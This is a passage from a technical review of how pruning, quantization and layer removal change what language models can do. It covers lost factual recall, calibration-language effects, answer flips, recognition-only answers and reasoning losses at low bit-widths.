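They pruned two sizes each of OPT (13 and 30 billion weights) and LLaMA (13 and 33 billion) with SparseGPT. This method removes weights in a single pass and adjusts the remaining ones so that each layer's output on a calibration sample stays close to the original. They repeated the main tests with Wanda, which doesn't adjust the remaining weights, and on two versions of Pythia-12B. For each task they report the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of the unpruned figure, so a model that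 had answered 60% of the questions correctly could fall to 57%.

| Task | OPT and LLaMA, SparseGPT | Wanda | Pythia, SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| WebQuestions, closed-book | 40% | – | – |
| TriviaQA, open-book | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| NaturalQuestions, open-book | 60% | – | – |
| DissentQA, overriding | 70% | – | – |
| Labelling rows by a linear rule | 60% | 50% | 50% |

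Perplexity was a weak indicator of lost factual recall. At 40% sparsity, average recall on TriviaQA had already dropped by more than 5%, but perplexity had risen only from 10.9 to 11.1 in OPT-30B and from 6.6 to 7.1 in LLaMA-13B.

Part of the gap between recall and row labelling comes from the scoring. With two possible labels, guessing gets half the rows right. If a model labels 80% correctly, a 5% drop takes it to 76% and removes 13% of its margin above guessing. Guessing rarely produces the right answer to a trivia question, so the same 5% limit is stricter for recall. Guessing rarely works on open-book and overriding questions either, yet accuracy on them held up to higher sparsities than recall did.

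A higher overriding score may reflect weaker recall. OPT-30B's accuracy on these questions rose by 9.7% after pruning, possibly because pruning weakened the stored answers and made the model more likely to follow the passage.

Jin and colleagues conjecture that storing more independent facts takes proportionally more weights, while one small set of weights can handle many kinds of in-context learning. Another possible explanation is that SparseGPT discards facts because its calibration sample doesn't contain them. Almost every passage in the sample uses the weights that carry information forward from earlier text, but few, if any, mention Jack Higgins.

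A comparison of unpruned models favours the conjecture. Jin and colleagues tested OPT models of different sizes, each trained separately, so neither pruning nor calibration could affect the result. Going from 30 billion weights to 13 billion lowered closed-book accuracy by more than 5%, but a model with 6.7 billion lost no more than 5% on open-book questions. Small models seem to have too little room for facts, no matter how they were made small.

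They also pruned LLaMA-13B's attention and feed-forward components separately. Attention components move information between positions in the text, while feed-forward components process each position on its own. Removing 60% of the feed-forward weights reduced accuracy on TriviaQA by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. The feed-forward components contain about twice as many weights, so the comparison is uneven, but the two cuts harmed row labelling about equally. This fits earlier work that located stored facts mainly in the feed-forward components.

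### The Junk DNA hypothesis

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Junk DNA Hypothesis* that a network's small weights hold knowledge that difficult tasks need. These weights look disposable because removing them has little effect on simple tasks. The title refers to DNA that doesn't code for proteins, which biologists once dismissed as junk but later found to include some DNA that regulates genes.

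To test this, they pruned the smallest-magnitude weights from a pretrained model in one pass and then fine-tuned what was left, training it further on examples of one task. They fine-tuned the complete model in the same way and compared the two. They knew that pruning in stages, with retraining between cuts, would do less damage, but they chose the cruder method so that the small weights would be the only difference between the two models. The sparsities at which the scores fall are therefore weak evidence of how much a careful engineer could prune.

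They varied difficulty within a task in several ways. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model for classifying text, on between 10% and 100% of the available examples, treating scarce data as the difficult case. They had Vicuna-7B, a chatbot built on LLaMA, answer questions with and without supporting documents. They also compared translation between Russian and Vietnamese, which were plentiful in the model's pretraining data, with translation between Gujarati and Burmese, which were scarce. Removing just 5% of the weights noticeably lowered the scores for Gujarati and Burmese.

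To compare tasks, they defined difficulty as the gap between human and model scores, divided by the human score. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, people score 97.8 and RoBERTa-Large scores 96.2, so the difficulty is 1.6%. On CSQA, which tests common sense, the scores are 89.0 and 72.1, so the difficulty is 19%.

| Comparison | Easier case | More difficult case |
|---|---|---|
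| Amount of fine-tuning data | With 70% or 100% of it, 30–50% of weights could go without loss | With 10% or 25% of it, at most 20% could go |
| Access to documents | With them, 30–50% of weights could go without loss | Without them, scores fell at 5–10% sparsity |
| Small weights kept but left out of fine-tuning | On SST-2, no loss with 90% of weights frozen | On CSQA, no loss up to 70% |

In the title of a later version of the paper, Yin and colleagues say that pruning harms difficult tasks "irreversibly and monotonically". Their evidence for "irreversibly" is a test in which they let the pruned weights take new values during fine-tuning. These models still did worse than models that had kept their small weights, even when those small weights stayed frozen. A shortage of adjustable weights can't explain this, so the original values must have mattered. But the test shows only that this repair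 failed. Fine-tuning on one narrow task gives a model little chance to relearn what it had learned from a huge body of text. Experiments on removed layers, covered later, tried broader training.

"Monotonically" means that scores keep falling as the cut deepens. Yin and colleagues measure this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if every deeper cut lowers the score. They also compressed Vicuna-7B by simplifying its tables of weights instead of pruning them. The correlation was 0.90 for closed-book questions and 0.94 for the easier version, in which the model had the full supporting text. Scores on the easier version therefore fell at least as steadily. Rank correlation ignores the size of each drop, so it can't show that difficult tasks lose more.

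The definition of difficulty is a bigger problem. A model relies more on its pretraining when it has few examples to fine-tune on or is given no documents. These tests therefore overlap heavily with Jin and colleagues' split between recall and use of the prompt, and may show little about difficult reasoning. Yin and colleagues also acknowledge that a task would count as easy under their human–model gap if people and models both did badly on it.

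The closed-book result strengthens the case that calibration is not the only cause of lost facts. Magnitude pruning uses no calibration sample, yet Vicuna pruned this way still lost its ability to recall facts before its ability to answer from documents.

### Rarity, difficulty or lack of redundancy

Pruning might mainly remove rare knowledge, whatever difficult tasks need, or functions that have no duplicate elsewhere in the network. The chest X-ray studies supported the first possibility, but for facts in language models, the best recent test is evidence against it.

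Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, applied eleven pruning and quantization methods to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They grouped questions by how well known their subjects are and measured what fraction of their original accuracy the models kept on each group. After mild compression, the models kept similar fractions for well-known and obscure facts. After heavier compression, they usually lost a larger fraction of their accuracy on well-known facts, although they still answered those questions correctly more often than questions about obscure facts.

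This is good evidence against the rule that pruning removes rare facts first, but weaker evidence that rare facts survive pruning better, because some questions about obscure people have guessable answers, such as which sport a person plays. Suppose a model correctly answers 45% of questions about well-known people and 15% of questions about obscure people, and that 8 percentage points of each score come from guessing. If pruning destroys half of the real recall in both groups, the scores fall to 26.5% and 11.5%. The model then keeps 59% of its accuracy on well-known people and 77% on obscure people, even though it lost the same share of recall for both.

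Difficulty doesn't reliably predict which abilities suffer first either. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) pruned twelve public models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, to 30% sparsity by magnitude, and separately quantized them to 4 bits. They measured how much less probable the correct answers became in mathematics, code and multi-step question answering. The order in which these abilities suffered differed between model series, and the size of the change varied about a hundredfold. In the Pythia models, question answering improved at some sparsities and got worse at others. These results are evidence against any fixed ranking of abilities by fragility. They don't refute Jin and colleagues, because Cheng and colleagues used only 64 test items per ability and didn't compare recall with use of the prompt.

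Pruning can damage some uses of information in the prompt more than others. Zhang and Lange (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, pruned four models that turn requests into commands for household devices, fine-tuned them afterwards and tested them on more than 19,500 examples. The models lost specific details before they lost the general intent of a request. A model might still recognise a request to dim a light but choose the wrong lamp or brightness. Such details vary between homes, so getting them right depends partly on using the context.

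Redundancy explains more of these results, but whether a component is redundant depends on what the engineer measures. Each attention component has several heads that work in parallel. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), researchers removed heads that looked redundant on one benchmark from GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models. Scores on that benchmark held steady or improved, but the models reproduced far fewer training passages word for word. Random pruning sometimes suppressed more passages, but it raised GPT-2-XL's perplexity from 10 to 147. The targeted method removed heads that were redundant for the benchmark but useful for verbatim recall. Many engineers would welcome this loss, since the passages may be private or copyrighted.

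A network can also compensate for a missing part. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed half of the eligible attention heads, including many of the ten most important for retrieving information from the prompt. Other components made up for some of the loss, but less of it in larger models. More weights therefore don't guarantee more backup, and a model's ability to use its prompt may depend on a few heads that pruning could remove. Jin and colleagues wouldn't have seen this because they pruned individual weights, not whole heads.

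Jin and colleagues conjecture that thousands of unrelated facts can't share the same few weights. This gives a reason to expect, before any pruning, that stored facts will go first. It is more useful than saying that whatever has least redundancy goes first, which is close to a tautology if the only way to find out whether a function has a backup is to delete it. Jin and colleagues' split between recalling facts and using the prompt has held across three model families, two pruning methods and separately trained small models, all from 2023 or earlier. The broader claim that pruning harms difficult tasks first has not held up as a general rule on current models.

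### Calibration text and the choice of experts

Many current language models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain dozens or hundreds of small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. Qwen3-30B, for example, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per layer for each token. Using only a few experts at a time saves computation, but the whole model still has to fit in memory, so engineers have an incentive to delete entire experts.

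A recent method called REAP scores each expert on a calibration sample:

S = average of g(x) × ‖f(x)‖ over the tokens x that the router sends to that expert.

Here g(x) is the weight that the router gives the expert for that token, and ‖f(x)‖ is the size of the expert's output. The average covers only tokens that reach the expert, so an expert that receives few tokens can still get a high score, whereas averaging over all inputs would lower its score. But an expert that receives no tokens from the sample scores zero, so REAP removes it first.

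Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, tested how much the language of the calibration text matters. Lithuanian makes up 0.17% of a recent large web crawl, and English 42.6%. They made 48 pruned models by removing 25% or 50% of the experts from four models, using calibration text in English, Lithuanian or an even mixture, from either Wikipedia or European Parliament proceedings. They gave each model the same 900 four-choice reading-comprehension questions in both languages.

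Removing 25% of the experts with English calibration caused a median loss of 1.7 points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. The worst case was Qwen3-30B, calibrated on the English parliamentary text. Its Lithuanian accuracy fell from 89.9% to 22.3%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but testing in English alone would have shown only a drop from 94.3% to 93.3%. Pruning also harmed translation into Lithuanian much more than translation into English.

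Jin and colleagues found that accuracy on open-book tests, where the prompt contains the answer, survived 50–60% sparsity in English. The Lithuanian reading-comprehension questions also come with the passage that contains the answer, but accuracy on them collapsed after a smaller cut. The two experiments used different methods and models, but they suggest that a model's ability to use its prompt survives pruning only for the kinds of text that the pruning takes into account.

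The difference came from a small minority of experts, since English and Lithuanian calibration kept 90–94% of the same ones. But in the last layers, eight experts accounted for 55–72% of expert selections on Lithuanian text, compared with 19–39% on English text, and English calibration removed some of the eight used most for Lithuanian. Rasymas and Kvedaras also cite a finding by Su and colleagues that deleting three of Qwen3-30B's 6,144 experts can break the model. The number of surviving experts is therefore a poor guide to what a model can still do.

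Lithuanian calibration removed most of the Lithuanian loss. At 25% pruning, the average gap between the Lithuanian and English losses fell from 23.5 points to 3.0. English comprehension was on average 2.5 points better than with English calibration, although predictions of ordinary English text got slightly worse. Part of that advantage probably comes from one model, Gemma 4, which lost 19.7 points in English when calibrated on English Wikipedia. The calibration sample was about two million tokens, which is tiny compared with the training text.

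The effect also occurs in ordinary models, not just mixtures of experts. Rasymas and Kvedaras cite work by Wen and colleagues in which Wanda pruning to 50% sparsity lowered accuracy on freely written answers by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. The results are milder for widely used languages. In studies Rasymas and Kvedaras review, calibrating on English also worked well for seven such languages at moderate levels of expert pruning, but did worse than alternatives when many experts were removed.

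Calibration on a subject can protect skill in it even under deep cuts. *OMP-MoE* (2026) reports tests of another expert-selection method on Qwen3-30B. With mathematical calibration text, the model solved 89.8% of school mathematics problems after losing half its experts, compared with 89.1% before. With code as the calibration text, its success on programming problems fell from 93.3% to 89.6%. Both tests measured the skills that the calibration text favoured. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026), mathematical calibration gave the best mathematics score, and general web text gave the best score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A more varied collection scored best on neither test but had the highest average across the two.

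Even two samples of general text can lead to very different results. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) describes pruning DeepSeek-V2-Lite twice, each time using a different sample to choose which half of the experts to remove. The two versions had 86.2% of their removed experts in common, but one scored 41% on MMLU and the other 23%, no better than guessing. The method also replaced each deleted expert with a fixed output estimated from the sample, so the choice of experts may account for only part of the gap.

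*Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the subject of the calibration text changed roughly a quarter of the selected experts but shifted average accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.6 points. After pruning, the method trains the smaller model to imitate the original (distillation), which may have compensated for the different choices of experts. The average covers general English tests, so it would not reveal a loss in another language.

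The Lithuanian result closely fits Scott's pattern in one respect, because the pruning method took no account of a language missing from its sample, and the model largely lost that language. But an engineer who thinks of Lithuanian can test for the loss beforehand and, with a modest amount of extra measurement, prevent most of it without much harm to English. When half of the experts were removed, though, even the models calibrated on Lithuanian lost 6 to 15 points in that language.

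## Compressed models that keep their score and change their answers

An engineer who tested only in English would have missed the Lithuanian loss. A benchmark score can also stay the same when the model's answers to its questions change, because accuracy measures how many questions the model got right, not which ones. Many language-model benchmarks are also multiple-choice, so a good score shows that a model can pick an answer from a list, while most users want it to write one.

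### Flips

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After compression, it gets 50 of those wrong but correctly answers 50 others that it used to get wrong. It still scores 70%, although 100 answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls each of these changes a flip. It doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would have raised the count on MMLU by 43%.

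They quantized Llama-2 and Yi chat models, with 6 to 70 billion weights, using six schemes. Accuracy usually stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme, which stored the weights in 8 bits and did not quantize the activations, caused almost no flips. Under one 4-bit scheme, 8–16% of answers flipped on MMLU but only 3–6% on an easier test of everyday common sense. Among larger models, the rate was 12–30% on school mathematics problems and 2–4% on TriviaQA. Recall of stored facts was therefore fairly stable here, although it suffered first when Jin and colleagues pruned models.

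Gains roughly match losses even though the model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and on a four-option question a wrong answer that changes may just become another wrong answer. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. In Llama-2-70B, the average margin on MMLU was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones, so a small disturbance changed wrong answers more often. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

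On the 1,000-question test above, those rates would mean 35 right answers lost and 40 wrong ones changed. If the model picked its new answers to those 40 questions at random from the other three options, about 13 would be right, and the score would fall by about 2 points. For the score to stay within a point, at least 25 of the 40 would have to be right. That is plausible for near-ties, since when a wrong option ranks narrowly first, the right one may well be second.

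Dutta and colleagues call flips only a warning that behaviour has changed. To show harm, they used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, and had GPT-4 mark the answers out of ten. Llama-2-70B scored 7.43 before quantization and between 6.80 and 7.23 afterwards, depending on the scheme. But all six comparisons use the same score for the original model, so if that score was high by chance, all six drops look too large. Llama-2-13B gained 0.35 under one scheme, and they attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's marking. Noise of that size could also explain much of Llama-2-70B's drop. They also read the answers and found that the 4-bit model's were more rambling and often didn't follow instructions, though they picked their ten examples from about 30 questions with such problems.

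### Measuring the distance between two models

Dutta and colleagues propose judging a compressed model partly by how far it has moved from the original. Flips are one measure of this. Another compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token v. If p is the original's probability and q the compressed model's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v)).

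Total variation is a simpler measure of the same thing:

TV = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|.

Total variation and KL divergence are usually averaged over many positions in a text. Suppose the original model gives option A 52% and option B 48%, and the compressed model reverses them. Total variation is 0.04, KL is 0.003, and the answer changes. On another question, the original gives 95% and 5%, and the compressed model gives 80% and 20%. Total variation is now 0.15 and KL is 0.094, about 30 times as large, but the answer stays the same. This second change doesn't affect accuracy, although the model has become much less sure.

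Over a whole benchmark, flips and KL rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 altered copies of 19 models with their originals and counted how often the most probable next token changed. The rate was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL was less reliable for comparing results across models and texts. In 11% of such comparisons, the copy with the lower KL had more changed tokens, while the same happened with total variation in 1%. KL is less reliable because a few tokens on which two models differ greatly can dominate its average.

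Neither measure shows whether the changes do harm. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B on school mathematics, at the same KL divergence from the original model. Both changed nearly the same share of tokens, but magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8.

### How many flips are losses

A model that scores two options almost equally can switch between them because of rounding errors unrelated to compression. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on the hardware or on how many requests a server handles at once. The noise floor for flips is the number of answers that change when only these conditions vary.

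Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested two models from Cloudflare that choose one option from a fixed list. They used the same 2,400 public questions throughout and counted every changed answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another.

| What changed | Answers changed, 9-billion model | Answers changed, 27-billion model |
|---|---|---|
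| Server restarted, original 16-bit weights | 0 | 0–4 |
| Server restarted, 8-bit weights | 5 | 0 |
| Server restarted, 4-bit weights | 20 | 4–22 |
| Different software, batch size or low-level routine | 6–10 | 13–16 |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 21–51 | 25–39 |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 139 | 84–136 |

Quantization to 4 bits changed about four to seven times as many answers as the largest source of noise, while the milder 8-bit format barely exceeded it. Both models come from one family and ran on one machine, and most of the restart figures come from a single pair of runs, so the noise may be higher elsewhere. Still, these results suggest that most of the flips Dutta and colleagues found at 4 bits were real effects of quantization. Their 8-bit scheme that caused almost no flips also supports this, since random variation would have flipped answers under that scheme too.

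Changed answers don't necessarily mean that a model has become less accurate. On the full set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit format changed 1,000 of the larger model's answers. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another. Blagojevich and Sunderland stress the 436 that got worse, but a difference of six between losses and gains is no evidence that the model got worse overall. If each of the 866 flips had been equally likely to go either way, losses and gains would typically differ by about 29 (the square root of 866). The other 4-bit format made 762 answers worse and 560 better, a difference of 202 where chance would typically give about 36. This is a real loss, and it appears in the accuracy score as a drop of 0.65 points.

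Most of these changes were on questions that had been near-ties. Questions on which the larger model had given its first choice a probability below 70% made up 17.7% of the set but 79% of the second format's changes. Where the original had given its first choice at least 90%, only 28 of 19,233 answers changed. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites an earlier study that found a similar pattern, in which 4-bit quantization lowered confidence in the true answer mostly on questions where the full model's confidence was already low. A company that uses such a model to sort complaints may care about every changed answer, but few of the changes took away anything the original did reliably.

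Flips could still hide a loss if they were mostly harmful for one kind of question and mostly helpful for another. Blagojevich and Sunderland checked for this in their smaller model, using a set of customer requests, some of which fall outside what the system can handle. The 4-bit formats changed 2.0–2.6% of the answers to out-of-scope requests and only 0.2% of the others. Some changes were harmful and others helpful, so the model did not get measurably worse at spotting out-of-scope requests. With one 8-bit format, it did get slightly worse at this, by 0.66 points, with no loss on ordinary requests. To separate hidden losses from flips between nearly tied answers, other experimenters would have to sort their flips by type of question and test whether losses exceed gains within each group.

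### Answers that a model can choose but not write

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a pruned model that passes a multiple-choice test can still write the same answers in *The Benchmark Illusion*, the source of the Swahili result mentioned earlier. Their paired-item test gave a model the same question in several forms. Each prompt contained a passage and a question about it in one of nine languages, with 200 questions per language. In open generation, the model wrote a short answer. In multiple choice, the researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each of four given answers and took the highest. They also checked whether the right answer appeared anywhere in a wider search, which either followed the five most promising partial answers at once (beam search) or drew ten answers at random.

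Wen and colleagues pruned Qwen3-8B to 50% sparsity with Wanda and looked at the questions that the original model had got right both when writing the answer and when choosing it. On 28% of these, the pruned model could still choose the right answer but no longer wrote it. They call such answers recognition-only. The share was 12% in English, 34% in Russian, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. On the same set of questions, the share was 39% for Mistral-7B and 50% for Phi-3-mini.

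The comparison includes only questions that the original model got right, so it can show losses but not gains. Reshuffled near-ties would therefore also produce some answers that the compressed model can recognize but not write. But they can't explain the overall scores, where accuracy on written answers fell from 46.9% to 37.8% while multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 86.8%.

Writing an answer is harder than choosing one from a list because the right answer competes with every possible alternative. A model usually writes by taking the most probable token at each step. Suppose the original model gives 40% to the first token of the right answer and 30% to the first token of a wrong one, and pruning changes these to 28% and 33%. The pruned model now begins the wrong answer, and the rest of its text follows from that beginning. In a multiple-choice version, that wrong answer may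 not be on the list, so the model still chooses the right one. Drawing several answers and checking whether any is right also hides the damage. If the first token settled the whole answer, ten random draws would include the right one 99% of the time before pruning and 96% afterwards.

The measurements fit this explanation. In recognition-only cases, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 among about 152,000 possible tokens, compared with 17 on questions that the original model had already failed. The share of questions on which ten draws included the right answer fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Adding one solved example to the prompt is a more practical repair than drawing ten answers, because a user wouldn't know which of the ten to believe. The example cut the gap between the original and the pruned model from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic,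 but only from 10.0 to 7.5 in Bengali. Ten draws recovered 59% of the pruned model's failures in Swahili but 12% in Bengali and Telugu, so more of the loss in those two languages may be permanent.

Wen and colleagues conclude that pruning often makes a model rank an answer lower without erasing it. That may also be true of stored facts, but they can't tell from this experiment, because the passage in the prompt supplies the information. The wrong options were correct answers to other questions, so a model could probably do well just by choosing the option that appears in the passage. The marking was also strict. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century", which was counted as an error even though the two answers agree. In some of the cases classed as recognition-only, then, the pruned model just gave a less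 specific answer, and a solved example may help partly by showing the model what kind of answer to give, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

In smaller Qwen models, pruning also damaged the ability to choose the right answer from a list. Wen and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and only the two largest, with 8 and 14 billion, clearly got worse at writing answers than at choosing them. They suggest that small models have less redundancy, so pruning removes information they need even when the right answer is among the options. But Phi-3-mini, which is smaller than Qwen3-8B, had one of the highest shares of recognition-only answers, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. In the small Qwen models, an engineer could notice the damage from a falling multiple-choice score.

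Calibrating in several languages improved the model's accuracy both at writing answers and at choosing them from options, but left a gap of about 44 points between the two. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that better calibration doesn't solve the problem. But the unpruned model had almost as large a gap (90.0% against 46.9%), so pruning doesn't account for most of those 44 points. An engineer can easily find what pruning adds to the gap by asking the same questions without the options.

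### Quantization in less common languages

Quantization tends to harm less common languages more, but the harm depends heavily on model size and bit-width. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) reports tests of five models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, on 55 language pairs. The larger models still translated well between most pairs, even at low bit-widths. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights got worse, especially in languages with little training data. Some models could translate from Indic languages that their developers had not officially included in training, and in some cases quantization removed this ability entirely.

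In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026), Soualhi tested 4-bit versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 in eight languages. The models gave no valid answers in some less common languages and non-Latin scripts, and which ones were affected depended on the model family. Performance held steady in other combinations of language and subject, and apparent gains were within the noise.

With 3-bit weights, the difference between languages is larger. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) found that perplexity rose two to four times as much in other languages as in English in models with fewer than 4 billion weights. Thomas then trained a small correction for each language, which took less than 20 minutes and added 0.12% to the number of weights. For languages in non-Latin scripts, the corrections reversed 70–83% of the rise in perplexity but recovered only 17–28% of the lost accuracy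 on a multilingual version of MMLU, so checking perplexity alone would have made the repair look more complete than it was.

The calibration sample matters here, as it did for expert pruning. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) reports that a multilingual sample gave a quantized Llama-3.1-8B its lowest average perplexity across ten languages.

### Quantization and long reasoning

Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer, so one changed token near the start can alter everything after it. Even so, in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found little loss at moderate settings when they tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights on mathematics, science and programming. Storing weights and activations in 8 bits lowered accuracy by at most 1 point. Storing only the weights in 4 bits had a similarly small effect, although the smallest model lost 1.4 points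 on average. Using 3 bits was risky, and accuracy fell up to four times as much on difficult competition problems as on school mathematics.

Random variation makes small differences on such tests hard to interpret. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran unchanged models on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, always taking the most probable token. For one 7-billion-weight reasoning model, the standard deviation in accuracy across these set-ups was 9 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, and 1 point on MATH-500, which has 500. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports that 4-bit quantization usually had little effect on general benchmark scores but caused larger drops on long problems such as the 2025 AIME. For Qwen3-30B, most of the drops on reasoning tests were under 4 points, which is about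 one problem on a 30-problem contest.

The losses at 3 bits are far too large to be noise. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-weight model fell from 85.6% on MATH-500 to 71.6% with one 3-bit method and to 47.0% with another. With the second method, the model's chains of reasoning also grew from about 5,200 tokens to 23,400. A 14-billion-weight model lost only 4.0 points on average with that same method.

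Lotfi and colleagues sorted the small model's errors with GPT-5, after checking its judgements against human ones. The original model made 72 errors, and in 19 of them it had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. The worse 3-bit version made 265 errors and had abandoned the right answer in 139 of them. This resembles the recognition-only answers, since the model could still find the right answer but didn't give it. Longer chains of reasoning leave more room to reach the right answer by luck, so some of the 139 may not have been firm conclusions.

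To repair this, the researchers lowered the model's scores for 50 words while it was writing. These were words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", which often mark the start of a new line of reasoning. The model abandoned up to 58% fewer right answers, and its accuracy rose by up to 14.2%. Penalising randomly chosen words had no consistent effect. Much of the loss remained, but the method recovered the rest without retraining the model.

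Training can recover more, but unevenly. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026), three small Qwen3 models scored zero on five mathematics and programming tests after being cut to an average of 2.79 or 1.88 bits per weight. Distillation brought them back to 86% of their original performance on short questions, but to much less on long derivations. A test with only short questions would therefore overstate the recovery.

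A similar difference between benchmarks appears when models read long texts. Models cache intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, and engineers often quantize this cache too. *D-Quant* (2026) reports that an existing method, using about 2 bits per value, lowered Qwen3-8B's average score from 41.6 to 38.7 on one long-text benchmark and from 87.3 to 65.9 on another. On the longest texts in the second benchmark, with 128,000 tokens, the score fell from 72.1 to 33.8. *D-Quant*'s own method scored 86.5 on the second benchmark with almost the same number of bits, so most of the loss came from how the older method rounded the numbers.

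## Layers removed from language models, and what further training restores

Depth pruning removes whole layers from a language model instead of individual weights, heads or experts. The smaller model runs faster on ordinary hardware, without special support for skipping zeros. Researchers have measured what this breaks and how much further training restores.

### Why a model can work with layers missing

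Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers called blocks. Each block contains an attention component and a feed-forward component. A token enters the stack as a list of numbers, x₀, and each block adds something to the list:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + fₙ(xₙ),

where fₙ is the computation inside block n. The final output is therefore a sum, x₀ + f₀(x₀) + f₁(x₁) + …, with one term per block. Deleting block n removes one term, and the next block receives xₙ instead of xₙ₊₁. If block n adds little, these are nearly the same, so the next block can still use its input. The small difference carries through every later block, so deleting an early block should do more harm than deleting a late one.

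Engineers therefore look for blocks that add little. A common score, Block Influence, is one minus the cosine similarity between a block's input and output, averaged over sample text. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction.) Engineers remove the blocks with the lowest scores first.

Like an averaged score for single weights, this one can undervalue a block that is important for only a few tokens. Suppose a block changes 98% of tokens by 0.01 on this scale and the other 2%, perhaps digits, by 0.5. Its score is about 0.02. A block that changes every token by 0.03 scores higher, so the engineer deletes the first block, even though it changes that 2% of tokens far more than the second block does.

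Depth pruning looked very promising in 2024. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed blocks from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights. They chose the run of consecutive blocks whose input and output differed least in direction, then gave the pruned models recovery training on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. The Llama-2 models kept about the same accuracy on MMLU until roughly half of their blocks were removed, then suddenly fell to chance. The drop came with 35% of blocks removed in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models.

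Other measures got worse much sooner. Prediction of web text deteriorated steadily as more blocks were removed. Llama-2-70B's scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell with any amount of pruning. MMLU accuracy held up even when the model had to write out its reasoning first, so having to write at length wasn't the main reason GSM8K scores fell. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the earlier blocks store knowledge and the deeper ones carry out computations such as mathematical reasoning. Jin and colleagues had found that models lost stored facts first when individual weights were pruned, but their models had to supply the answers, whereas MMLU lists four options.

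### What breaks first

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, measured six abilities in models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights, small enough to run on a phone. The abilities were structured output (writing data in a required format), function calling (naming the right software tool and giving it the right arguments), instruction following, mathematics (GSM8K), safety (refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones) and knowledge (MMLU). They used Block Influence to choose which blocks to remove, and removed enough from each model to damage it while leaving some ability to measure, so the sizes of the losses aren't comparable between models.

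They report retention, the pruned model's score divided by the original's. Points from guessing inflate this figure. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, kept 76% of its MMLU score but did no better than chance. The corrected measure is

(score after − guessing score) ÷ (score before − guessing score),

with a guessing score of 0.25 for knowledge, 0.5 for safety and zero for the rest. These are the corrected figures before any recovery training:

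| Model (blocks removed) | Function calling | Mathematics | Structured output | Instructions | Safety | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (2 of 16) | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.39 | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (7 of 28) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B (4 of 24) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| OLMo-2-1B (2 of 16) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.09 |

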